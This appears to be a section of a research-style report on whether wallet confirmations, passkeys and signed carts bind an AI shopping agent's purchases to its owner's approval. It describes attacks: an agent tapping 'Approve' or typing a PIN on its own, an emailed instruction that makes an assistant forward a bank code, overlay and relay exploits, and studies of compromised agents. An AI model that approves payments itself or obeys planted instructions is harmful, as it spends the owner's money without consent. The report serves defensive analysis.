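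The same uncertainty affects the record of the approval. Fortune (2026) quotes Forestell, a Visa executive, on purchases where the buyer's intent and the shop's processing were both correct but something went wrong in between. Forestell said Visa was changing its token framework and the data it captures to prevent this. A record would help trace such an error if it contained both the owner's request and the shop's order, but a record of only the agent's summary would match the approval screen even if the screen was misleading.

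### What kind of check is it?

Several kinds of approval use Face ID, Apple's face recognition system. An app can request a platform biometric check, which is a face or fingerprint check without a wallet payment sheet. A website or app can also request a signature from a passkey, a cryptographic key that the user unlocks with the same face or fingerprint. Apple Pay combines Face ID with the double press.

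The descriptions of ChatGPT Wallet don't make clear which kind of check it uses. Pogorelec lists Face ID, a fingerprint "or a similar check". Steele (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*, quotes OpenAI on "biometric checks and clear records of authorization". Both descriptions fit either a platform biometric check or a passkey belonging to OpenAI or a card network. None of the accounts mentions a double press of the side button.

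OpenAI already supports passkeys for ChatGPT accounts. As of June 2026, its help page described using them to sign in and as an extra identity check, but not to approve purchases. OpenAI could therefore verify passkey signatures before it launched the wallet, which makes it plausible that the wallet uses them but doesn't show that it does.

### What a face check proves to an app

When an iPhone app requests a Face ID check, iOS shows the prompt and the Secure Enclave compares the face with the enrolled one, as it does for Apple Pay. The app never receives the face data. In the simplest version of the check, it receives only a yes or a no.

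A "yes" from a Face ID check means that someone whose face the phone recognises was there at that moment, but it contains no information about the shoes being bought. The person may not be the account holder, because a couple sharing a phone can enrol the second partner's face as an alternate appearance. If the app allows the passcode as a fallback, a "yes" may mean only that someone or something entered the code.

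The result of a Face ID check is useful to the app, but a server has less reason to trust it. If the app only reports that the check succeeded, the server can't tell that report from one sent by altered software that skipped the check. A better-designed app creates a signing key in the Secure Enclave and requires a face match each time it uses the key. The server stores the matching public key and can then verify a signature on each approval. The app can also make the key stop working if someone enrols a new face or finger, so a thief who knows the passcode can't approve purchases by adding their own face.

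Even this stronger version lacks Apple Pay's double press, and the owner normally taps "Approve" on the screen instead. An agent in a data centre can't tap the owner's phone, but an assistant that operates apps on the phone might be able to tap "Approve" while the owner is reading, and the owner's face could then complete the check. Android can ask for another tap after it recognises a face, but this is also an ordinary on-screen tap.

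The two approvals also unlock different things. In Apple Pay, the Secure Element withholds the payment data until the Secure Enclave authorises the payment, so the chips themselves enforce the rule. With ChatGPT Wallet, the card network issues the substitute number after the approval. If the network verifies a signature from the owner's device, a fault at OpenAI alone shouldn't be enough to obtain a number. If it relies on OpenAI to report the owner's approval, the safeguard is only as good as OpenAI's servers. OpenAI says it requires a check for every purchase, but that statement doesn't specify who enforces the check.

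### What a passkey signs

A passkey is a pair of keys that a device creates for one website or service. The service keeps the public key, and the private key stays on the device or syncs to the owner's other devices. To check the passkey, the service sends a fresh random value called a challenge. The owner unlocks the private key with a face, fingerprint or PIN, and the device uses it to sign the challenge.

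The signature covers two pieces of data joined together:

signature = Sign(private key, authenticator data ‖ SHA-256(client data))

The authenticator data include a hash of the service's domain name and markers for whether a user was present and whether the device verified that user. The client data include the challenge and the address of the site that requested the signature. A fake shop at another address therefore can't get a signature the real service would accept, and nobody can reuse an old signature because each challenge is different.

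A passkey signature is better evidence than a bare "yes" because the service can check it without trusting the app's report. But it is still only evidence that the user signed in, since the standard passkey prompt names the service but not the item or its price, and the signed data have no field for a purchase.

A company could tie the signature to the purchase by computing the challenge from the order. Its server would hash the order for size 10 shoes at $84.20 together with a random value and use the result as the challenge. If someone changed the size afterwards, the signature would no longer match. However, the owner never sees the data behind the hash, which is also a weakness of the order hash that a shop can add to an Apple Pay payment.

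Passkeys are becoming common at checkouts where people do their own shopping. PYMNTS's *Payment Processors Compete on Checkout With Passkeys* (2026) reports that payment processors are adding device-based checks for eligible card purchases, for example when a shopper pays with a card the shop has saved. These checks can show that the cardholder was present. Shoppers who chose the item themselves need little more, but someone whose agent chose it also needs to find out what they are buying.

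For an agent that runs on the owner's computer, the PIN is the weak point again, because the agent may be able to type it. Synced passkeys also increase the number of devices an attacker could use. According to OpenAI's help page, a synced passkey may be available on every device signed in to the same account, so the approval doesn't have to come from the owner's phone. A key that stays on one phone, or on a physical security key that requires a touch, is harder for an agent to use.

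### A payment dialog that the browser draws

Secure Payment Confirmation, a web standard from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), adds the missing purchase details to a passkey. It was designed for banks and card payments, and a purchase with it would go as follows:

1. The bank registers a passkey on its customer's device.
2. At checkout, the shop's page gives the browser a challenge from the bank, the passkey's identifier, the payee, the total and the name of the card.
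3. The browser shows the payee, total and card in its own dialog.
4. The customer approves and unlocks the passkey.
5. The device signs the challenge together with the payee, total and card details that the browser displayed.
6. The bank checks the signature and compares the signed details with the payment it has been asked to make.

An ordinary passkey works only on the site it belongs to. Secure Payment Confirmation lets the shop's page request a signature from the bank's passkey, so the customer doesn't have to leave the shop. The bank still verifies the result. If a dishonest shop gives the browser a total of $84.20 and then requests $842.00, the bank can see that the signed total is different.

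This comes closer to dynamic linking than a face check in an app does. It also has an advantage over Apple Pay, because the standard puts the displayed payee and amount in the data that the bank verifies. Apple's documents don't explain how the issuer verifies those details for Apple Pay.

The standard's dialog doesn't list the goods, so if an agent orders shoes in the wrong size from the right shop at the right price, the dialog shows no error. The dialog is also not a trusted display.

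The browser may not be independent of the agent either, since Google makes Chrome and runs the agent that uses Chrome's auto browse feature. The dialog sits outside the shop's page, so the page can't change it, but an agent that controls the whole screen might still click the dialog's buttons. The fingerprint or face check would then be the remaining barrier.

An agent in a cloud browser has the same problem with passkeys as with Apple Pay, because the owner's passkey is on a device somewhere else. Some systems let a phone supply a passkey to a nearby computer, but the cloud browser runs in a data centre, too far from the phone for this to work. Browser support is also limited, mainly to Chrome and browsers built on the same code.

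### The signed cart in AP2

Google's Agent Payments Protocol lists the goods in the signed data. The first version calls the signed order a cart mandate. It contains the items, price and delivery details, and the shop must sign it before the buyer does, which commits the shop to supplying those goods at that price. Under the specification, the shop itself should sign, not an agent.

The shop's signature covers a hash of the cart and should expire quickly. Google's documentation for the first version suggests 5 to 15 minutes. A short expiry protects the shop from having to honour an old price, but an owner who is asleep when the agent finishes will need a new cart in the morning.

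The buyer then approves on a trusted surface, and the buyer's device signs hashes of the cart and of a second document, the payment mandate. The payment mandate carries the payment details to the card network and issuer, and can also show them that an agent was involved and whether the buyer was present. The two hashes tie the payment to one cart, so if someone attached the buyer's approval to a different order, the mismatch would show.

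For the shoe order, this closes a gap in Apple Pay's standard payment token. If someone changed size 10 to size 9 after approval, the hash of the cart would change and the buyer's signature would no longer match. If the agent had put size 9 in the cart from the start, the signature would be valid, as in the attack by Louck and colleagues. The buyer could then catch the mistake only by reading the size.

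AP2 has stricter requirements for the screen than for the key. Version 0.2 bans language models in the trusted surface, which should prevent the agent from rewording the order. But the ban doesn't restrict who owns the software, so the company that runs the agent could presumably supply the surface too. "Trusted" also has a narrower meaning here than in a trusted display, because excluding language models doesn't protect the screen from a compromised operating system.

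The first version of AP2 expects the buyer to authenticate during the purchase and describes the buyer's key as "typically" hardware-backed, which allows for a weaker key kept in ordinary software. The protocol also doesn't require a physical press, as Apple does. Google's early sample code only simulated the signing step on the buyer's device, so a working demonstration of AP2 doesn't by itself show that a secure chip was used to approve the purchase.

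The table compares these methods with Apple Pay on a Face ID phone.

| Method | Who draws the purchase details? | What does the approval produce? | Are the goods in it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple Pay | iOS, from the shop's data | A payment token, after a face or passcode check and a double press | Only if the shop hashes the order |
| Platform biometric check | The app | A yes or no, or a signature if the app uses a protected key | Only if the app signs the order |
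| Ordinary passkey | The app or website | A signature on a challenge | Only if the service computes the challenge from the order |
| Secure Payment Confirmation | The browser | A signature on the payee, total and card | No |
| AP2 signed cart | A trusted surface without a language model | A signature on hashes of the cart and payment | Yes |
| ChatGPT Wallet | Almost certainly OpenAI | A record of the purchase and a substitute card number | The owner reviews the items; how the record binds them is unclear |

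### Who should control the screen?

The company that runs the agent has the best information to show the owner. A wallet sheet may show a shop's name and a subtotal, while the agent company's app can list the trail shoes in size 10. The app could also show the order beside the owner's original request, which neither Apple nor the shop has. The accounts of ChatGPT Wallet mention the items, the total and the card, but not the request, so OpenAI may or may not show it.

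The request should appear in the owner's own words. AP2's first version has a field for a plain-language description of the request, but the shopping agent writes it and the owner confirms it. If the agent has misunderstood "trail shoes", its description and its cart will contain the same mistake and seem to support each other.

The company behind an agent can also show what the agent rejected, such as the cheaper T-shirt in the AgentLAB example. A payment sheet can't, because the shop has no reason to list a cheaper product there and the wallet has no access to the search. The agent's log may contain errors too, but the owner can at least check a line such as "cheaper pair out of stock".

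However, the same company runs the agent and the screen. How much that matters depends on what goes wrong. If a planted review has misled the model, the company can still display an accurate order, as long as separate code takes the details from the shop and the model can't edit them. This requires a proper barrier between two parts of the company's software rather than a different company, but the owner has no practical way to inspect that barrier.

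A fault or break-in at the company is more serious, because it could affect the agent, the review screen and the record all at once. Steele notes that OpenAI has to win over customers who have read about AI hallucinations and OpenAI's admissions that its models committed cybersecurity breaches. Those admissions make it reasonable to want an approval that the agent's company can't produce by itself, though they don't show that an agent can alter ChatGPT Wallet.

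The company's interests could also differ from the owner's. OpenAI takes no cut of these purchases for now, Constantin reports, so a hasty approval earns it no commission. A company that earned one would have a reason to make refusing slightly harder than approving on its screen. OpenAI also expects to let owners approve purchases in advance, which would make its own rules matter more than any single screen.

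Moving the confirmation screen to a separate payment company reduces these risks. In the checkout that PayPal planned for ChatGPT, the buyer confirms with an existing PayPal login or a passkey and approves in PayPal's interface. PayPal can then refuse to pay unless it collected the approval itself. But PayPal normally wouldn't know that the buyer had asked for size 10 unless ChatGPT passed that on, in which case PayPal would be relying on the agent's company again.

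Wallet companies may not be independent of the agent either. Google draws the Google Pay sheet and runs Gemini, and Apple draws the Apple Pay sheet and makes Siri AI. If Siri began buying things, Apple would control both the agent and the screen, as OpenAI does. Apple's main advantage would then be the hardware behind the double press. Third-party iPhone apps can request Face ID, but they can use that hardware for payments only through Apple Pay.

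The two screens could work together. OpenAI's app could show the owner's request beside the shop's signed order, including the size, and Apple Pay could then ask for a protected double press to approve the payee and the total. This would add a step to every purchase. For the press to cover the size as well, the shop would have to include a hash of the same signed order in the Apple Pay request and check it before sending the shoes.

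## Can a wallet payment go through without a real confirmation?

A wallet payment can sometimes go through without a real confirmation. Apple Pay lets an iPhone pay at a ticket gate without a double press, and researchers have used that exception to take money from locked phones. On Android, a malicious app can hide what a person is really tapping. A thief who adds a stolen card to their own phone can confirm payments with their own face. An agent that operates its owner's phone or computer may also be able to approve a payment sheet by itself. The table shows which test each case fails.

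| Failure | Test it breaks | What the cardholder does |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse of transit mode | Who detects the approving action? | Nothing |
| A covered or hidden screen | Who draws the screen? | Taps a button while seeing something else |
| A stolen card in a thief's wallet | None of the four | Nothing at the time of the purchase |
| An agent that operates the device | Who detects the approving action? | Nothing |

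### Payments from a locked iPhone

Apple introduced Express Transit in May 2019 with iOS 12.3. A commuter holds an iPhone against the reader at a ticket gate, and the phone pays without a face scan, a passcode or a button press. This keeps the queue moving, and fares are small. But some owners may have the mode on without having chosen it. According to Apple's 2021 security target for the iPhone SE, the phone enables Express Transit for the first credit or debit card added to the Wallet app. The owner can then pick another card or turn the mode off.

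Radu, Chothia and colleagues (2022) showed in *Practical EMV relay protection* that attackers could use this exception to pay for much more than train fares. Equipment held close to a locked iPhone could imitate a ticket gate and relay the payment to an ordinary shop terminal, altering some of the messages on the way so that the terminal treated the payment as approved. The researchers tested payments of up to £1,000 and found no limit on the amount. An attacker could use a stolen phone or one still in its owner's bag.

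The attack on shop terminals worked only with a Visa card on an iPhone. With a Mastercard, the team could relay a payment from a locked phone only to a terminal registered to a transport business. A locked Samsung phone approved only payments of zero, and the transport company charged the fare afterwards. An attacker could therefore relay a Samsung payment to another ticket gate but couldn't buy goods with it. The iPhone had no such limit. According to heise's *Public transport Express Mode function on iPhone*, iOS apparently accepts the reader's indication that a payment is small without checking the amount.

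Apple and Visa each thought the other should fix the problem. Apple suggested that Visa more carefully check the data from the phone that can show whether it verified its user, along with the code for the type of business taking the payment. A payment with no user check would look normal at a ticket gate but suspicious at an electronics shop. Visa replied that Samsung phones didn't have the problem, so Apple should change Apple Pay. Radu and colleagues modelled both proposals in Tamarin, a tool for proving properties of security protocols, and found that either one would limit the attack.

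Neither company had made the change when the paper came out. The researchers' page, *Our Attacks on ApplePay-Visa & Visa-Level1*, says they told Apple in October 2020 and Visa in May 2021, and that fraud checks hadn't stopped any of their test payments. In January 2023 they reported that the attack still worked.

The attack also worked in April 2026, when the YouTube channel Veritasium took $10,000 from the locked iPhone of technology reviewer Marques Brownlee. MacRumors' *Here's How Researchers Stole $10,000 From MKBHD's Locked iPhone* (2026) reports that Apple described this as an issue with Visa's system. Visa said that such fraud was very unlikely at scale and that customers could dispute the charge. The companies gave similar answers in 2021, when a Visa spokeswoman called contactless fraud schemes "impractical to execute at scale in the real world", according to City AM's *iPhone users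 urged to remove Visa from Apple Pay*.

Visa has a point about scale, because the attacker needs special equipment and has to get it close to each phone. heise notes that it is unclear whether criminals use the method at all. The attack also works only if the victim has a Visa card set up for transit, which Daring Fireball's *Apple Pay Express Mode for Transit, When Used With a Visa Card* (2026) complains the video takes more than 15 minutes to explain. An owner can avoid the attack by choosing a different card for transit or turning Express Mode off. Still, Visa's promise to refund victims doesn't replace a confirmation, which is supposed to stop the payment before it happens.

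The laboratory evaluations behind Apple's certificates didn't cover the one kind of payment known to go through without a press. Apple's 2021 security target excludes Express Transit payments, even though a payment from a locked phone in someone's bag closely resembles the "silent transaction" that Apple lists among its threats. It also excludes payments from an iPhone whose battery is too low to run iOS. In that state the phone can still pay at a gate, and the only signal is a vibration. The exclusions make sense for an evaluation of strong customer authentication, since these payments have none.

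A shopping agent couldn't use the flaw to pay, because the attack needs equipment beside the phone and a shop terminal, while agents buy online. But the flaw shows the risk of allowing exceptions to the button press. Where Apple has allowed one, the Secure Element can release payment data without a press, however well the wire to the button works. If a wallet company ever let agents make small purchases without a press, the phone itself would need to enforce the limit. Samsung's zero-value rule did that for fares, whereas the iPhone relied on a message from the reader.

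### Screens that hide the payment

Android lets one app draw over another, which is how a chat app can keep a floating bubble on the screen. A malicious app can use such an overlay to cover the text of a prompt while leaving its button exposed, so the person taps the real button without seeing what it approves.

The best-known demonstration is *Cloak and Dagger* (2017), in which Fratantonio, Qian and colleagues combined permission to draw overlays with permission to run an accessibility service, which can read the screen and tap buttons for people with disabilities. An app with only the overlay permission could mislead people but couldn't easily tell how they had responded. If it had only the accessibility permission, it could tap buttons, but the owner would see the results. With both, a malicious app could operate the phone while hiding what it was doing, and so steal PINs and login codes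 or install another app that had every permission.

None of the 20 people who tried the researchers' app suspected an attack, and none could point to anything unusual even after being told the app was malicious. At the time, Android automatically granted the overlay permission to apps from Google's Play Store, and the researchers used overlays to trick people into granting the other permission the app needed. Google acknowledged the problems but had no comprehensive fix when the paper appeared, because most of them came from Android's design.

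Google has since made these attacks harder. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2024) explain in *Beyond the Surface* that users now have to allow overlays for each app in the phone's settings. Since Android 12, an app can also block other apps' overlays from appearing over it, according to Google's *Secure sensitive activities*. Developers can tell Android to discard any tap that passes through an overlay. But Google says that Android has no default protection if the overlay covers only the price and leaves the button clear, and the app has to detect the overlay and ignore the tap itself.

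Even phone makers apply these protections unevenly. Zhou and colleagues examined eight commercial versions of Android from five companies, covering Android 10 to 13, and found 49 system windows that lacked overlay protection. On the Samsung and Xiaomi versions, these included the window for changing the phone's default payment app. The manufacturers had confirmed 15 of the 49 by publication.

The study also describes the windows that most need protection, which open in a single step, do something sensitive and take only a tap or two. People who reach a window through several screens have more chance to notice what they are doing. A payment sheet that an agent has opened closely fits the description of a risky window, because the agent has gone through the earlier screens and the owner sees only the last one.

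It isn't clear whether the Google Pay sheet blocks overlays. Google says Google Pay relies on Android's security model and app permissions, which is too general to settle the question. A shop presumably can't add the protection itself, because Play services draws the sheet, not the shop's app. If the sheet is unprotected, a malicious app could cover the real total with a false one.

Blocking overlays may not be enough. *TapTrap* (Beer, Squarcina and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to hide a screen without an overlay, by misusing the animations Android plays when it switches screens. The malicious app needs no permissions, so the phone's owner gets no warning from the permission system. The attack worked on Android 15 and got past the existing defences, which look for overlays.

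Beer and colleagues analysed 99,705 apps from the Play Store. They found no sign that any of them used the attack, but 76.3 percent were vulnerable to it. All 20 participants in a study failed to notice at least one version of the attack. The 76.3 percent covers apps in general and isn't an estimate for wallets. A payment may also require a fingerprint or PIN after the tap, and an attacker would then have to hide that request too, or make it look like part of something harmless.

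Android has probably fixed this problem. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-48621* (2025), an entry in the vulnerability list of Spain's cybersecurity institute, describes a high-severity tapjacking flaw in the code that handles transitions between screens in Android 13 to 16. The date and description match TapTrap, although the entry doesn't name it. Google (2025) says in its December bulletin that phones with the security patch of 5 December 2025 or later have fixes for all the issues listed there. Phones that no longer receive updates would stay exposed.

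An Android agent could need the same two permissions that Fratantonio and colleagues combined: accessibility access to operate other apps, and overlay access to show its progress in a floating panel. In 2017, only 17 of the 4,455 top apps they examined asked for both. A planted review that misleads the agent's language model wouldn't normally let an attacker draw a fake payment sheet, because the app's ordinary code controls the panel. But someone who took over the app, perhaps through a malicious update, would already have the permissions to draw one. Protected Confirmation would resist this attack better than a payment sheet, since Android can't draw over its prompt.

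All of this research concerns Android. It doesn't establish how well iOS protects the Apple Pay sheet against other apps.

### A stolen card on someone else's phone

If a thief has the number, expiry date and security code of someone else's card and manages to add the card to an iPhone, Apple Pay works as designed for the thief. The Secure Enclave compares the thief's face with the face enrolled on that phone, which is also the thief's. The double press is genuine and the payment cryptogram is valid. This fraud passes all four tests because they cover only a single purchase and don't check whether the phone's owner also owns the card.

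The check that could stop the thief happens earlier, when someone adds the card. Apple's 2021 target describes the process. The person types in the card details or captures some of them with the camera. The phone sends them to the card issuer through Apple's servers, along with information about the person's account and device. The issuer, or a company acting for it, decides whether to accept the card and whether to ask for more proof. It may offer a choice of a text message, an email or a phone call. For a text or email, it sends a code to contact details it has on file.

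The reliability of the later confirmations therefore depends partly on the weakest of these checks. A code sent to the real cardholder stops a thief who has only the card details, but not one who phones the cardholder, pretends to be the bank and asks for the code. If the issuer asks for no further proof, a thief may need only the card details.

People can also add a card from the bank's app. The steps are similar, but the app uses a one-time password in place of the card's security code. This is probably harder to abuse, because the thief would first have to get into the victim's bank account. But it wouldn't help if the issuer still accepted cards typed in by hand with a weaker check.

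Agents could make the codes easier to steal. If a cardholder lets an assistant read their email and the issuer sends a code there, an attacker could email the assistant instructions to forward the code, without having to deceive the cardholder. Planted reviews mislead shopping agents in the same way. This is an inference from how the two systems work, but it is a good reason to keep an agent away from the email and text messages where bank codes arrive.

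The victim can't remove the card from the thief's phone, because Apple's tools only remove cards from a person's own devices. The issuer or card network can suspend or remove it, even if the thief's phone is offline. Replacing the plastic card isn't enough, because the thief's phone has its own device account number, which the issuer also has to disable.

The wrong person could also use the owner's phone. The iPhone SE in Apple's 2021 target can store up to five fingerprints. Apple doesn't list adding a fingerprint among the events that disable the phone's cards, so a partner or thief who knew the passcode and enrolled a finger could probably pay.

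### What stops an agent from approving the sheet?

An agent that can complete the payment sheet on its owner's device doesn't need to deceive anyone. The most direct defence on Android is fairly new. Google says that in Android 16, developers can mark part of a screen as sensitive, which stops apps with the accessibility permission from reading or tapping it unless they have declared themselves to be accessibility tools. Google's examples include login screens and transaction confirmations.

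Google wrote the rule to stop malware, but it also restricts agents. If a bank asks for approval in its own app and has marked that screen as sensitive, an AI agent running on the phone can neither read the request nor tap "Approve". The bank can do this without special hardware, so it is much easier to adopt than Protected Confirmation.

The rule applies only if the app's developer opts in, and it isn't clear whether Google has done so for the Google Pay sheet. Google says that developers often turn the protection on indirectly, because the setting that discards taps through overlays can also enable it, so the sheet may already have it.

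The exemption for accessibility tools is another weakness, because it depends on an app's own declaration. Google can't simply remove it, since people who use screen readers need to pay for things too. An agent designed for blind users might legitimately qualify, and could then read and approve screens that the rule blocks for other agents. The rule also concerns apps with the accessibility permission, and an assistant built into Android might operate the screen another way.

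Some agents work from screenshots instead. An app can ask Android to keep a screen out of screenshots and recordings, so such an agent might not be able to see the total or find the button. This is a weaker barrier, because an agent that knew the layout could still tap the button without seeing it.

An agent that gets past the payment sheet may still face the phone's identity check. If Android accepts simulated taps on that screen, an agent that knows the PIN could enter it. The agent might learn the PIN by watching the owner type it, even if the owner never shares it. Android hides the contents of password fields from accessibility services, but Fratantonio and colleagues still captured PINs in 2017. An owner who lets an agent operate the phone would be safer approving payments with a fingerprint than with a PIN.

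On a Face ID iPhone, the double press stops the agent even if it knows the passcode. The protection is less certain on a Touch ID iPhone, because Apple doesn't make clear which physical action accompanies a typed passcode. This uncertainty affects every purchase by owners who haven't set up Touch ID or have switched it off for Apple Pay, since the phone then requires the passcode, according to Apple's 2021 security target.

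Macs are harder to assess. Apple Pay on a Mac with a fingerprint sensor accepts the owner's password as well as a fingerprint, and an agent running on the Mac may be able to type. It could complete a payment that way only if macOS accepts simulated typing in the payment prompt and doesn't also require a physical action. Apple's description of secure intent doesn't settle either point. A Mac without a sensor may be safer because it passes the payment to the owner's iPhone or Apple Watch, which an agent on the Mac doesn't control.

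## Do people check what they confirm?

A payment sheet protects buyers only if they read it. A phone can prevent an agent from pressing the button, but it can't detect whether the person who pressed it wanted the purchase or just wanted to dismiss the prompt.

### A fingerprint for a diet plan

In 2018, two iPhone apps that posed as fitness trackers tricked people into approving payments with their fingerprints. On first use, each app asked for a fingerprint scan to show a personal calorie tracker and diet recommendations. Moments after the finger touched the sensor, a purchase prompt for $99.99, $119.99 or €139.99 appeared for about a second, according to WeLiveSecurity (2018). If the person had a card attached to their Apple account, the payment went through. If someone refused to scan, one of the apps showed a "Continue" button and then tried again. Apple removed both apps after victims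 complained.

These were App Store purchases charged through the person's Apple account, so they didn't involve the Apple Pay sheet. They are still relevant to wallets because Apple Pay on a Touch ID device also relies on a single touch. In the scam, the fingerprint was genuine and the prompt showed the real price, but the victims had decided to touch the sensor before the price appeared.

The trick didn't work on the iPhone X, which The Daily Dot notes required a double click as well as a face check. The owner had to make a new movement after the prompt appeared, which gave them a moment to read it.

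The double press doesn't protect people who have been misled about what they're confirming. A scam app could tell people to double-click to see their diet plan, and some of them would. A shopping agent can mislead its owner by mistake. If the agent writes "Your size 10 shoes are ready, double-click to finish" and the cart contains size 9, its owner will press the button deliberately, thinking the order is for size 10.

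### Checking a bank transfer

Online banks have long relied on customers to compare payment details. *An Experimental Investigation of the Usability of Transaction Authorization* (AlZomai, Alfayyadh and colleagues, 2008) examined systems that ask the customer to approve each transaction through a second channel. In the version tested with users, the bank texts the customer the payee's account number, the amount and a code. The customer checks the details and types the code into the bank's website. Malware on the computer can change the payee, but the text message will then show the wrong account number, so a careful customer can stop the payment.

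Many customers didn't notice that the account number had changed. In a follow-up paper, *Display Security for Online Transactions* (Alzomai, Alfayyadh and Jøsang, 2010), 21 percent of attacks succeeded when half the digits had changed, and 61 percent succeeded when only one digit in eight had changed.

The experiment is old, and long numbers are much harder to check than a shop's name and a total of $84.20. But these customers had entered the transfer themselves and knew where to find the correct number, an advantage that an agent's owner lacks.

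Alhanahnah and Chadwick (2016), in *Boosting usability for Protecting Online Banking Applications Against APTs*, suggest that people missed changes to transactions partly because they tend to see what they expect to see. They propose a device that reads the payee's number and the amount aloud as well as displaying them. In trials, people were less likely to accept a subtly altered transaction with a software prototype of this device than with devices that only displayed the details.

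Even so, Alhanahnah and Chadwick thought a card reader already common in Germany might be preferable. The customer types some of the transaction details into the reader, which uses them to calculate the code. If those details differ from what the bank received, the code is wrong and the bank stops the payment, even if the customer didn't notice the difference.

A shop could borrow this idea for agent purchases. Retyping a whole order would be tedious, but the owner could enter just the shoe size, and the shop's server could compare it with the cart. The owner would then have to remember what they wanted, which is harder to do without thinking than agreeing with what is on the screen.

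Warnings are a less dependable remedy. heise online's *Digital payment transactions* reports on a German survey in which only 16 percent of scam victims recognised the scam after a warning message. Many took the warning as a sign that they were doing everything right. The figure probably understates how well warnings work, because it excludes people who heeded one in time and so never became victims.

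### Approving an agent's work

In newer experiments, people judge what an agent is about to do. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and gave each of them 12 requests to approve or deny. The agent was handling email, cloud documents and procurement, and half of its requests broke a restriction the user had set. In one example, the user allowed only summary totals to go to an auditor. The agent asked to send the auditor a file that had a harmless name but was built from the raw invoices.

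Each volunteer saw one of four approval screens:

| What the screen showed | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Those details, the user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
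| The same facts, arranged to state their combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

A wallet sheet is most like the first two screens, since it describes the pending payment but not the owner's request or the agent's earlier steps. Showing reviewers that information helped considerably, but they still approved almost a quarter of the harmful requests on the best screen. After adjustment, the last screen did 7.9 percentage points better than the log, but this advantage is uncertain because the 95 percent interval ran from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse.

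These reviewers were probably more suspicious than ordinary shoppers. They had agreed to judge an agent's requests, and half of them were bad. A shopper whose agent has bought the right thing thirty times in a row has much less reason to check the next purchase.

In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested people who weren't expecting an attack. Each of the 303 participants did three of nine realistic tasks with agents the researchers had secretly compromised. Afterwards, the researchers asked whether anything had seemed unusual. Among people who had seen only a general disclaimer at the start, the rate of noticing was 8.6 percent. Before the tasks, about three-quarters had felt confident they could spot problems with AI.

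One of the nine tasks was close to shopping. Participants had to choose the best transport for a trip, and the agent inflated one company's price to make another look better. Only 7.9 percent noticed. When an alert interrupted them and required a response, the rate rose to 15 percent. For a cover letter that the agent had spoiled, the same kind of alert raised the rate from 6.3 to 40 percent. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to the effort of checking, because a bad letter is obvious once someone looks at it, while a travel plan takes much more work to check.

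Nobody in this study pressed a button to pay, so it doesn't show whether people who notice a problem would refuse a payment. Still, a payment sheet would do little to help buyers catch the inflated price. It interrupts the buyer as the alert did, but it would accurately show the price of the wrong choice.

*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) has more encouraging results. Its 22 participants each completed eight tasks on websites with manipulative designs, and supervised eight others by watching recordings of Operator, an early browser agent from OpenAI. When the agent asked for confirmation, such as before placing an order, they almost always examined what it had done. On a site that slipped an extra item into the cart, 70 percent of the people working alone and everyone supervising the agent avoided buying it.

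That perfect score may reflect the agent more than the supervisors, because Operator had avoided the extra item on its own in an earlier test. In that test, it also stopped to ask its user about five other traps. Supervisors were much less consistent on those five. They avoided a confusingly worded checkbox 82 percent of the time, but an optional registration that looked compulsory only 25 percent of the time. These percentages are rough, since each condition had about 11 people per task.

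### When people approve spending they never asked for

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) comes closest to testing agent purchases. Its 113 participants, all US residents who worked outside the software industry, supervised an agent through a scripted day that included a trip to the airport. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had requested. Two of those cost money: a $25 airport lounge pass and $12 of travel insurance. The prompts described each action in plain language, including the amount.

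Among the 34 people who had to approve every action, 32 percent bought the lounge pass and 35 percent bought the insurance. They spent an average of about eight seconds on each decision. Some may have pressed "allow" without reading, but others may have read the prompt and liked the idea of the lounge, especially since the money wasn't theirs. An approval screen can make an agent's unrequested purchase look like an offer, so the owner considers whether it sounds nice instead of whether they asked for it.

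Suppose an owner asks a shopping agent for plain running shoes and the payment sheet also lists a $10 cleaning kit. A clear label lets the owner refuse the kit but also advertises it, which is a harder problem for a shopping agent than inattention.

### Does frequent asking make people careless?

Alzomai and colleagues expected that checking every bank transfer would become tedious and make customers apathetic. Yan's results don't fit a simple version of that idea. One group wrote its own rules in advance for which kinds of action the agent could take, which it had to ask about and which it could never take. They saw an average of 10.9 prompts instead of 18, yet when the agent asked about the lounge pass or the insurance, 61 percent approved each one.

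Fewer prompts therefore didn't make people more careful. The comparison has weaknesses, since this group saw a spending prompt only if their own rule was set to "ask", and Yan assigned extra participants to it after the initial randomisation. People who had told the agent to ask first may have felt that the rule already protected them. The sessions took about 11 minutes, too short to show what happens after months of prompts.

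Reports from people who use agents on their own files give some idea of what happens over longer use. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports and found that the user's review had contributed to the problem in 105. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. These are all reports of trouble, so they can't show how often approval works. But they suggest that people who get too many prompts may stop answering them altogether.

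Many wallet users are already in the habit of double-pressing to pay for coffee and groceries, where the only thing to check is a total they have just seen at the till. When an agent opens a payment sheet, they confirm with the same gesture but need to pay much more attention.

One answer is to ask for confirmation only when it matters. *Preference Is Not Permission* (2026) tests when a shopping agent should buy without asking, and finds that a person's liking for a product isn't enough to justify buying it for them. A simple check of whether the agent had sufficient grounds for the purchase reduced unwarranted buying and needed far fewer interruptions than confirming everything. People draw the line in different places, and a few judgements from the person concerned located it better than any choice of prompt or model. The owner might take a wallet sheet more seriously if it appeared only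 for doubtful purchases, but this hasn't been tested.

### Valid signatures at Bybit

In February 2025, thieves stole about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit, even though the wallet holding the money required several staff members to approve each transaction on separate devices that held their signing keys. The signers reviewed each transaction on a website run by another company, Safe, before approving it.

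The thieves had tampered with the website's code. The site displayed a routine transfer between Bybit's own wallets but sent the devices a different transaction, which gave the thieves control of the wallet. The devices showed technical data that didn't explain to the signers what the transaction would do. The signers pressed real buttons and produced valid signatures. Requiring several signers added little protection because they all relied on the same website to explain the transaction.

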